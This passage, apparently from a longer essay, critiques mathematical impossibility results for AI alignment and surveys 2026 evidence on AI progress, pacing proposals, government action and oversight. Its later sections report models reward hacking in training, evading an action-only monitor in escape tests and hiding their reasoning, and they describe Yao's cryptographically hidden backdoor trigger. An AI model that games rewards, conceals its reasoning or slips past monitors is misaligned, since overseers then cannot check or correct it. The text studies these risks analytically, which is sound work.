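The simulation argument derives its three options from a count, which critics could test with numbers. Some trilemmas about AI are presented as better supported because they rest on theorems, such as a proof that no AI system can have three desirable properties at once. But such a proof applies only to the formal definitions of those properties, while the summary of the result uses everyday words such as "safe", "trusted" and "general".

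### Rice's theorem and a program built to be checked

Much of this work draws on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties that are both behavioural, meaning they depend only on what a program does, and non-trivial, meaning some programs have them and others don't. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as its length. But safety depends on what an AI does, so the theorem applies to it.

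The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no checker can always determine whether a program will eventually stop. If there were such a checker, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Suppose a different checker could always determine whether a program will ever open a certain valve. To find out whether a program Q stops, we could write a new program that simulates Q and opens the valve when the simulation ends. The new program would open the valve if and only if Q stops, so the valve checker could be used to determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

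The theorem means that every checker fails on some program. It does not mean that some program defeats every checker, or that the program an engineer actually wants to check is a difficult one. Suppose a hospital pump must never give more than 10 milligrams of a drug, and a program that nobody understands calculates the dose. An engineer can put this planner inside a wrapper that the planner cannot change:

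1. Run the planner for at most one million steps.
2. If it has produced a number between 0 and 10, give that many milligrams.
3. Otherwise, give nothing.

Every run ends in step 2 or step 3, so the dose never exceeds 10 milligrams. This proof assumes nothing about how the planner works. Rice's theorem still rules out a procedure that sorts all possible pump programs into those that respect the limit and those that don't, but the engineer avoids the problem by writing a program that is easy to check. The proof doesn't show that the patient gets the right dose, which is much harder to define.

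Another way around the theorem is to let the checker return "don't know". Gumbau Mezquita derives another trilemma, in which no verifier of highly expressive AI can be infallible, complete (able to recognise every safe system) and tractable (fast enough to use) all at once. Completeness is often the easiest of these to give up. A regulator who approves only systems with a proof of safety will reject some safe ones, but will not approve any that lack the proven property. Rejecting safe systems becomes a serious problem only if no useful system has such a proof.

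Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can in principle check one fixed, finite system, but objects that a general AI will modify itself. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether it will still be safe after its next modification, and concludes that only a narrow AI that has stopped changing its behaviour can keep its certificate. This conclusion again confuses being unable to check every system with being unable to check any. The pump's planner could rewrite itself daily, and the wrapper's limit would still hold as long as the wrapper stayed in place. Gumbau Mezquita fairly describes such shielding as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness, but the sacrifice can be small.

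### Proofs for 123 software libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed that such proofs are possible at large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the proofs' total length as 180 million lines. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 test programs and all inputs under 64 megabytes. Within a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux, these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

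An input of 64 megabytes contains about 500 million bits, so there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs. Nobody could test them all, but the proofs cover every one. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because Claude only had to deal with these particular programs.

Claude can make mistakes, but these don't make the proofs unreliable, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). Other work reduces what people must take on trust. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers everything a Linux process does while running one program on the widely used x86 architecture. Because the proof is about machine code, it does not assume that the compiler, which translates the programmer's text into machine code, is free of bugs.

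Even a checked proof may establish the wrong statement. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress that a checked proof applies only to its own model and specification, and that writing these has become the bottleneck as AI makes proofs easier to produce.

That bottleneck is much tighter for a trained neural network. Programmers divide a software library into parts with separate purposes, and a proof can follow those divisions. A large neural network consists of billions of numbers that training adjusted together, and nobody can say what most of them are for. Engineers might prove that the software running the network never crashes, but this would not show that the network behaves safely. To prove that, they would also need a formal definition of something like "does not deceive its users", which nobody has. The libraries are therefore evidence against the claim that theorems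 make proofs of safety impossible, but not evidence that anyone can prove an advanced AI safe.

### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that as AI becomes more capable, its mistakes become more dangerous and its safety becomes harder to verify. Society demands a lower error rate because of the greater danger. Developers must then limit capability, accept risks they cannot verify, or find an entirely new approach to safety.

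The main theorem is about a system that takes m bits of input and can compute any true-or-false function of them. Its error rate is the share of inputs on which it acts unsafely. Yao proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. For problems in this class, a single counterexample proves the answer is "no", but nobody knows a fast method that always confirms a "yes".

The key step is to build, from any formula with m true-or-false variables, a system that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on all others. The system is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is a tautology. A fast method for verifying safety would therefore also be a fast method for recognising tautologies, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. Yao's claim that verification "requires exponential time" goes beyond the theorem, because nobody has proved that coNP-complete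 problems take that long.

This result concerns the worst case, in which someone has built the system from a difficult formula. It implies little about the systems that developers actually build. Claude's proofs cover programs with hundreds of millions of input bits and allow no errors, although the general problem is intractable. The successes for neural networks are much smaller. Yao mentions Reluplex, an algorithm that can verify some networks, but only for specific, bounded problems.

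The theorem also applies only to error tolerances below 2^−m, which is less than one bad input in the whole set. Yao nevertheless claims in the summary that the problem is equally hard for any practical threshold, such as one error in a million. If a system has 20 or more input bits, one in a million is above 2^−m, and the theorem does not apply. If it has fewer, there are at most 524,288 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. Yao also writes that a tolerance of one in a billion falls in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But the threshold shrinks as m grows, so that tolerance falls outside the region when the system is complex enough.

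Random testing can often establish an adequate level of safety. If a system handles three million randomly chosen inputs without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below one in a million. Testing may not settle cases where the error rate is very close to the acceptable limit, but it easily distinguishes a system that fails once in a thousand inputs from one that fails once in a billion.

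Yao's best reply is that random tests are a poor guide to advanced AI. A capable system with bad goals will look for unusual situations to exploit, and it may behave well during testing and badly afterwards. Even a tiny error rate can be too high if each failure is a catastrophe. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second with an error rate of one in a billion fails about every 11.6 days.

These are good reasons to worry about rare inputs, but they do not justify inferring the typical case from the worst case, because the theorem is about the hardest system to verify and the reply is about the most dangerous input to a given system. The pump's wrapper, for example, works even if its planner searches for the worst possible dose. The reply does show that a proof covering all inputs would be worth much more than a test.

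### Rare does not mean hard to find

Yao also argues that safe systems are too rare for training to find. There are 2^(2^m) true-or-false functions of m bits. If exactly one is safe, the chance that a random function is safe is 1 in 65,536 when m is 4 and about 1 in 10^308 when m is 10.

The same arithmetic would make it impossible to write a program that recognises even numbers. Only one of the 2^1,024 functions of ten bits gives the right answer for every number from 0 to 1,023, but a programmer can easily write it, because the program only has to check the last bit. A function's rarity matters to someone who picks functions at random, but neither programmers nor training algorithms do that. The assumption that only one function is safe is also extreme. If safety required a particular answer on 10 of the 1,024 inputs and allowed any answer on the rest, one function in 1,024 would be safe.

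A related theorem is about neural networks, whose behaviour depends on continuously adjustable numbers called parameters. Yao defines a safety margin for each setting of the parameters, counts a network as safe if its margin is at least ε, and claims that the safe settings have "measure zero", which roughly means that they take up no volume, as a line takes up no area. To prove this, Yao argues that a small change to a safe network can always push its margin below ε.

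That step fails. Yao states that the margin changes continuously with the parameters, so if a network's margin is above ε, it stays above ε under any sufficiently small change. Such a network is therefore surrounded by a region of safe networks with positive volume. Yao's own experiment is also evidence against the step. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) met the safety threshold. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but random sampling almost never hits a set of measure zero.

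Training may still reach a set of measure zero, or get close enough to it. Yao argues that a typical training path would miss such a thin target, but developers design training to head toward a particular result. A marble in a bowl rolls toward the lowest point, which has no area, and gets as close as anyone needs even if it never reaches that exact point. Training could still fail to make AI safe, because developers may reward the wrong behaviour or because the path may lead to a network that only seems safe. Both failures would come from where training is aimed, which is a separate problem from the target's size.

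In another theorem, Yao claims that no countable list of alignment techniques can align every system. His proof constructs a system designed to thwart every technique on the list. But he defines a technique as any algorithm that takes one system and returns another. That includes an algorithm that discards the original system and returns a program that always gives a safe default answer. This technique aligns every system, so the theorem is false as stated. It might hold for techniques that preserve a system's abilities, but that would require a different proof.

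### What the trap's three options cover

Yao calls the theorems "an airtight case" for the impossibility of alignment, but also "not a declaration of impossibility". The trilemma fits the second description better, since its last option, finding a new approach, assumes that a solution may exist. That option is also a catch-all, and Yao's example of systems that are "safe by construction" fits the pump, which needs no new paradigm.

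The option of accepting unverifiable risk is just as broad. Yao includes systems whose safety rests on testing and monitoring, which is how people deal with most technology. He estimates that commercial aviation is about 99.9999 per cent reliable after a century of learning from crashes. A developer who releases an untested model and one who releases a model after years of testing would both be choosing this option, so even if the list is exhaustive, it doesn't show how dangerous the choice is.

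### Two meanings of "catastrophe"

A companion paper by Yao, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), reaches more sweeping conclusions. A universal approximator is a type of system, such as a neural network, that can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if it is large enough. Yao's central theorem is that every useful universal approximator must have catastrophic failures.

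"Catastrophe" here is a mathematical term for an abrupt change. Yao uses it for points where a tiny change in the input produces a large change in the output. A thermostat that switches on the heating at 19 degrees has such a point and needs it to work. Yao even counts the boundaries between the straight pieces of a common type of network, where the output changes direction but does not jump.

In the corollaries, Yao then treats these abrupt changes as if they were harmful. He concludes that any AI able to solve the alignment problem must itself be unaligned, and that research into interpreting neural networks or using AI to verify AI is self-defeating. "Catastrophe" is ambiguous here in the way Howard-Snyder found "mentally bad" to be. The theorem is plausible if a catastrophe is just an abrupt change, which need not hurt anyone. The corollaries are alarming only if catastrophes are harmful,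 and Yao has not shown that harmful ones are inevitable.

Another error in the argument is the assumption that every system of a given type does whatever that type can do. Large networks can approximate very unstable functions, but a large network outputs zero for every input if its final weights are all zero. An unreliable AI can also produce a reliable guarantee if a separate checker tests its proof, as Claude's work shows.

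Yao's one piece of evidence that matters in practice is that researchers can often make a neural network misclassify an image by altering it imperceptibly. These "adversarial examples" show that real networks abruptly change their answers where they shouldn't. They are a good reason to distrust current systems, but they don't show that every useful system must have dangerous flaws.

### Safe, trusted and as capable as a human

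Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, have a much better proof. They show that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI, with these definitions:

- Safe: the system never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- Trusted: people assume that the system is safe.
- AGI: whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

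In the simplest version of the proof, an AI system A evaluates whether programs always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program G that runs A on G itself. G runs forever if A outputs that G always stops, and stops at once if A outputs anything else.

If A said that G stops, A would be wrong. If A is safe, it never says this, so G does stop. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that G stops. But A can't give that answer, so it fails at a problem humans can solve and isn't an AGI. The full proof extends this to systems that behave randomly or sometimes never answer.

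The theorem is correct, but the headline suggests a different claim because "safe" here means truthful. A system that gave accurate instructions for making nerve gas would count as safe, while one that made a harmless arithmetic error would not. In a revised version of the paper, Panigrahy and Sharan replace "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning". In the resulting trilemma, every AI system sometimes makes mistakes, lacks people's trust or fails at some problem that a human can solve. The third outcome is hardly a problem, since it requires only a single failure on a program designed to defeat the system.

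People fail at similar problems. Suppose someone asks Anna, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Either "yes" or "no" would be wrong. If she stays silent, a bystander can correctly say that she won't answer "no". The bystander can do this because the question is about Anna, not because the bystander reasons better. In the same way, a second AI system that trusted A could correctly say that G stops. Panigrahy and Sharan agree that their result doesn't show that humans are superior. They add that training a new version of A to handle G doesn't remove the problem, because someone can write another program that refers to the new version.

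The human proof that G stops assumes that A is safe. Under the definition of trust, if everyone stopped trusting A, they would lose this proof, and A might then qualify as an AGI without having changed.

Panigrahy and Sharan are unusually careful to show that their result doesn't depend on demanding perfect performance or on programs that run forever. They consider systems that give probabilities, which only have to be right to within 25 percentage points. For any such system that always finishes its work, some program provably stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but the system always abstains on it. They also prove a version with a time limit, in which people can quickly prove that a program won't stop within T steps, but the system needs almost T steps to reach an answer.

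The theorem depends on the worst case, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances". They suggest that programs which refer to the AI may become less artificial as AI systems become more general. The revised paper extends the theorem to judging whether a program will do something harmful, so an AI overseer would have a blind spot for certain programs that run a copy of the overseer. Engineers could guard against this specific weakness, for example by keeping the overseer's code secret.

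### Training on human feedback

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback cannot be representative, tractable and robust at once:

- Representative: the system's estimate of how highly people value its behaviour, averaged over the population, is within ε of the true average.
- Tractable: the required data and computation grow no faster than a polynomial, such as the square or cube of the problem's size.
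- Robust: when circumstances change or someone tries to manipulate the system, the average person still finds its behaviour acceptable with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The paper states that the number of operations needed to achieve representativeness and robustness together grows at least in proportion to 2^d, where d is the number of features that describe a context. Each yes-or-no feature doubles the number of contexts, so 50 features give about 10^15 of them. If people's values in each context were unrelated to their values in any other, developers would have to learn about every context separately.

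In practice, contexts have much in common. If each of the 50 features only made an answer somewhat more or less welcome, 50 numbers would describe all 10^15 contexts. Human values are more complicated than that, but the exponential growth comes from assuming they have no structure a model could learn. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their "complexity sketches" use worst-case reasoning that may overstate the resources needed. They recommend research into structured models of human values, which would help only if the worst case is not typical.

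The paper's definition of representativeness does not match its headline either. If half the population values a policy at +1 and the other half at −1, an estimate of zero is perfectly representative, even though it hides the disagreement that the paper is about. The definition requires only that the system accurately estimate how much people like the policy on average, not that they like it.

Estimating an average also takes far fewer samples than the 10 million to 100 million that Sahoo and colleagues say true global representation requires. If people rate a policy on a scale from 0 to 1, about 9,600 randomly chosen people are enough to estimate the average rating to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. The problem with current practice is that the raters are not a random sample. According to Sahoo and colleagues, they come mainly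 from Western, educated and rich populations, and developers often choose people who agree with one another. No mathematical barrier prevents developers from changing this. A system that must respect each group's values needs more data, but a theorem about such a system would need a different definition.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that developers could compromise by representing about 30 core values, testing against about 100 realistic scenarios, or using the enormous resources required where the stakes are highest. These compromises make the trilemma much less of an obstacle, since a system that passed 100 well-chosen tests and respected human rights might be good enough. Sahoo and colleagues don't say how much representativeness or robustness is sufficient, but they do say that current systems have "vast room for improvement before hitting theoretical limits", and warn developers not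 to use the trilemma as an excuse for bias.

### Generality, agency and alignment

Examples, but no theorem, support the "pick two" conjecture that an AI can't fully combine generality, agency and alignment. A chatbot that only answers questions is general and fairly well aligned but has little agency. A self-driving car has agency and does what people want, but it can only drive. Nobody yet has a reliable method of aligning a general agent.

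The examples show which combinations people have managed so far, and even the conjecture's proponent allows that new methods could make all three properties possible together. To turn the conjecture into a theorem, someone would have to define each property and show that more of two requires less of the third. Defining alignment as "never surprising its designers" might make the proof easy, because a general agent will meet situations that its designers did not foresee. But an agent can surprise people without harming them, so the theorem would not address the harm that alignment is meant to prevent.

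"Pick two" is more useful as advice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and recommends techniques for limiting one or more of these in systems that perform safety-critical functions. A car that drove better than any human would be autonomous and intelligent but not general, so the risk of losing control of it would be negligible. The advice is sound if limiting a property reduces the risk, even if a safe system with all three is possible. Developers at the frontier are not following it. The same document reports that frontier systems have become more autonomous, more general and more intelligent.

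### When the worst case matters

Impossibility theorems are most useful for refuting exaggerated promises. If a company claims to have a test that recognises every safe AI system and rejects every unsafe one, Rice's theorem refutes the claim without anyone having to examine the test. In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) defend such theorems as guidelines and warnings for researchers and policymakers. They conclude that theorems of this logical kind rule out guarantees of 100 per cent security. They also find that some impossibility theorems are too specific, or have implicit assumptions that limit their use.

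The theorems can also guide regulation. Yao proves that for any finite set of tests, some system passes them all but fails on an untested input. The proof is simple, since a system can behave well on every tested input and badly on another. The result doesn't show that ordinary systems behave this way, but a regulator who publishes a fixed list of tests gives developers an incentive to build systems that do well on exactly those tests.

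The worst case matters most when somebody is trying to bring it about. Yao describes a system that behaves normally until it receives a secret code, with the trigger protected by cryptography. If the code has 128 bits, a random test has about a 1 in 3 × 10^38 chance of finding it, and Yao argues that looking for the trigger in other ways can be as hard as breaking the encryption. Developers who train a system themselves can reasonably hope that they haven't created such a trigger by accident. They have less reason to hope that a system has no trigger if they get it from someone they distrust, or let one AI design the next.

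## What AI systems and governments have done so far

Theorems about the worst case do not show how AI will actually develop, but by December 2026 there was some direct evidence. Researchers had tracked the progress of AI models for several years, governments had begun to discuss restraints, and developers had tried alignment and oversight on working systems. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne want a survival story to hold for a few thousand years, so the usefulness of this evidence depends largely on how much such a short record can show about that period.

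### Measured progress

In October 2025 AI agents could do almost none of the work that people buy from freelancers online. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 240 finished projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, mostly bought from the professionals who did them. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. Each agent received the original brief and files, and trained evaluators compared its result with the professional's. The best agent had an "automation rate" of 2.5 per cent, meaning that in that share of projects its work was at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

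Thirteen months later the best score was 41.3 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports this score for the model of that name at high effort, compared with 17.9 per cent for the previous version and 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private for testing, and on that set the best score rose from about six projects to about 95.

The scores are strong evidence against the 2025 prediction that AI would soon level off at this kind of work. They are much weaker evidence that AI will become extremely powerful, because the index leaves out physical labour, projects that involve dealing with other people, and work whose success can be judged only after a delay. A system able to threaten humanity would probably need to do some of these things.

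The most striking result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how often prime numbers occur and had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the code proves the right statement and that several independently written checkers accept it.

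Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March he was fairly sure a proof would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked. If Tao was right, AI has helped to produce one or the other, so it is hard to argue that AI can't contribute new ideas.

The proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. By contrast, most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October each came from a single prompt. Williams adds that the intelligence needed for such a proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. This possibility is worth taking seriously because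 nobody has the equivalent of a proof checker for political strategies.

### Where the gains come from

One argument for a plateau is that companies will run out of money, chips or electricity for ever larger training runs. Its strength depends on how much of AI's progress comes from the size of those runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, addresses this with data from Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that set new records. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, or getting more out of the same computation. If methods keep improving, a chip shortage might slow AI down without stopping it.

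Improvements in training methods could run out too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models by pairing model designs with public text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The supply of new human-written text is limited, so if text written by AI turns out to be a poor substitute, the main source of these gains will run out. Patel and Han stress that they have no active reason to expect this. They also suspect that large models depend less on carefully chosen data than the small ones they trained.

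AI might find the better methods itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that Anthropic's research has accelerated in the past year and that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50 per cent. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and part of the acceleration comes from that. Tadepalli illustrates this with a model in which

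progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If AI quadrupled the research labour and computing power stayed the same, progress would be only about 2.1 times as fast. A laboratory that had automated most of its research could still be limited by its supply of chips.

### Exponentials and S-curves

All these measurements come from the part of the curve that AI has already climbed. Under exponential growth, performance multiplies by the same factor every year. An S-curve begins in almost the same way, then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Suppose performance starts at 1 and doubles every year, so that after t years it is 2^t. An S-curve with the same start and a ceiling of K is

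K × 2^t ÷ (2^t + K − 1).

The table compares the exponential with two such curves.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After five years, the S-curve with the lower ceiling is 3 per cent below the exponential, too small a gap for any test of AI to detect. After ten years, it is at half the exponential's value, and the difference is obvious. But data that still followed the exponential at that point would fit the S-curve with a ceiling of a million just as well.

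An S-curve falls further behind an exponential as performance approaches the ceiling. The gap is about 1 per cent at a hundredth of the ceiling and about 10 per cent at a tenth. So researchers who can measure performance to within 10 per cent, and who see no bend, can rule out ceilings up to roughly ten times the present level. Each further doubling without a bend doubles the lowest ceiling still possible and pushes back the earliest possible plateau, but observation can never rule out a plateau entirely.

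METR rates models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would take. The newsletter Understanding AI gives 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is a 45-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. If this growth followed an S-curve that levelled off at tasks of 1,000 hours, instead of an exponential, the figure for GPT-5 would be about half a minute lower, which is too small a difference to detect in data this rough.

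Some recent data suggest that AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to four measures of capability and compares how well each predicts data it was not fitted to. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributes to reasoning models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe a sharper change in the log-perplexity figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case after pretraining, the first stage of its training. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times as fast.

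Such an acceleration would be surprising if progress were about to plateau, but not if the plateau were further off, because yearly gains on an S-curve also grow until the curve is halfway to its ceiling.

How much AI progress seems to speed up or slow down also depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no scale like degrees Celsius, on which one more unit always means the same increase. Without one, "improving exponentially" and "hitting the wall" may describe the measure as much as the AI. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on the Remote Labor Index, but on another test of knowledge work that Anthropic lists, the score rose only from 61.5 to 66.1 per cent.

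Pretraining figures can understate or overstate progress in capabilities. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure closely related to perplexity. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Radar Digital's capabilities index, because reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, had improved them. Since early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining figures have improved much faster than before, but its models' measured capabilities have not accelerated as much.

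METR's evaluators face a similar difficulty. In a November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming more difficult to measure. If AI did reach a plateau, researchers might need some time to recognise it.

### Proposals to slow down

During 2026, many of the people who build AI began to ask for the means to slow it down. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the launch of their open letter on 28 July. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) later listed 1,171 signatories, including Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. They warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that its capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it.

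The letter also describes the race that Cappelen and colleagues consider the main obstacle to a ban. The signatories write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore want the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control how fast automated AI research advances. These tools would give people the option to buy time, but the letter doesn't commit anyone to using that option.

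In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) went further and called for companies to improve their models more slowly, though he added that "Progress will still seem fast". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit independent evaluators, and the government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes this waiting period as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

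Amodei opposes a general pause, and his proposals would delay extremely powerful AI without forbidding it. If ten generations of models separated today's AI from a system able to threaten humanity, a 90-day wait before each generation would add about two and a half years. A ban in the taxonomy's sense requires humanity to choose never to build such a system, so the survival story that depends on a ban could still fail even if every country adopted Amodei's principles.

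The extra time could still save humanity by making alignment or oversight more likely to succeed. In Gan's scenario, a company that devotes all its computing power to safety research halves the risk from its strongest model every 2.9 months, so each 90-day wait could halve it once. But Amodei's rule concerns using a model to build its successor, and a company might spend the wait selling the model instead of doing safety research.

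Companies can also delay training on their own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has done so. This is evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always prevail, but one company's delay doesn't change the risk from its rivals.

Amodei also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. His objection is a reason to calculate the probability of doom separately for each policy, as Cappelen and colleagues suggest in their footnote, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic of survival stories.

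### What governments have accepted

The US government has restricted particular models while opposing broad regulation. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that lets companies voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, less than three weeks later.

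The episode shows that a government can take a model out of use quickly. A ban would have to go further, because a developer that withdraws a model from customers can still train a stronger one. President Donald Trump has shown little interest in going that far. In November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

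A lasting ban would need China's agreement as well. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither phrase sets a limit on how powerful AI may become. Keeping AI under human control would be a form of oversight, and agreeing to do so might even make a ban seem unnecessary.

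The talks show that the two leading rivals are willing to discuss AI, which a ban would require. The lack of a ban in 2026 is very weak evidence about whether there will be one over thousands of years. It is stronger evidence for someone who expects extremely powerful AI within a decade, because a ban would have to arrive within the decade as well. Evidence of rapid progress therefore makes a timely ban less likely, even if it also makes more people want one.

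### Whether good behaviour carries over

Survival by alignment requires AI to behave acceptably in situations its developers never trained it for. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated this at Anthropic with older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how it acted when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero, although advising someone is a very different task from acting. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explains how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

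Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. This improved its score on the test but not its behaviour in separate audits. A developer who had run only the test would have thought the training had worked, which illustrates the danger of giving developers a fixed list of tests.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave a gloomier assessment in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is describing what often happens, so this is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' earlier finding that some kinds of training carry over. If a few methods work and many don't, developers need a reliable way to tell them apart, and only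 tests they haven't trained for can provide it.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, but in rare cases during training it tried to get a high score by means other than doing the task well.

None of these models could have destroyed humanity, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what a model with that ability would do. Their failures are stronger evidence, because if a method doesn't control a weak model's behaviour in an unfamiliar setting, developers can't yet rely on it with a strong one. The failures aren't decisive, though, since a stronger model may better understand what people want from it, and developers may replace today's methods before extremely powerful AI exists.

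### Whether people can keep watch

Oversight requires people to notice a dangerous system in time. Much of what they can observe today comes from the reasoning models write out before they answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when researchers ask them to, can better control what their reasoning reveals.

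The institute also ran tests in which researchers told models to escape from weak simulated confinement. Recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than older models did. Because the models were told to escape, the tests measure their ability to do so, not their inclination. Ability is still the relevant measure for oversight, which has to work on systems that do try to escape. The institute concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring models' visible reasoning.

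Developers can also damage this source of evidence by accident. In one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The case supports Grossi's warning that the layers of protection depend on one another, because a step meant to improve the model's behaviour made that behaviour harder to check.

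A passed test is weaker evidence of safety when a model can hide more. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that a model without them always passes a certain test. If a dangerous model could fake a pass 10 per cent of the time, a pass would lower that estimate to 2.4 per cent. If it could fake a pass 95 per cent of the time, the estimate would fall only to 19.2 per cent. A far stronger model would presumably be closer to the second case, so developers couldn't give its pass as much weight as they give one today.

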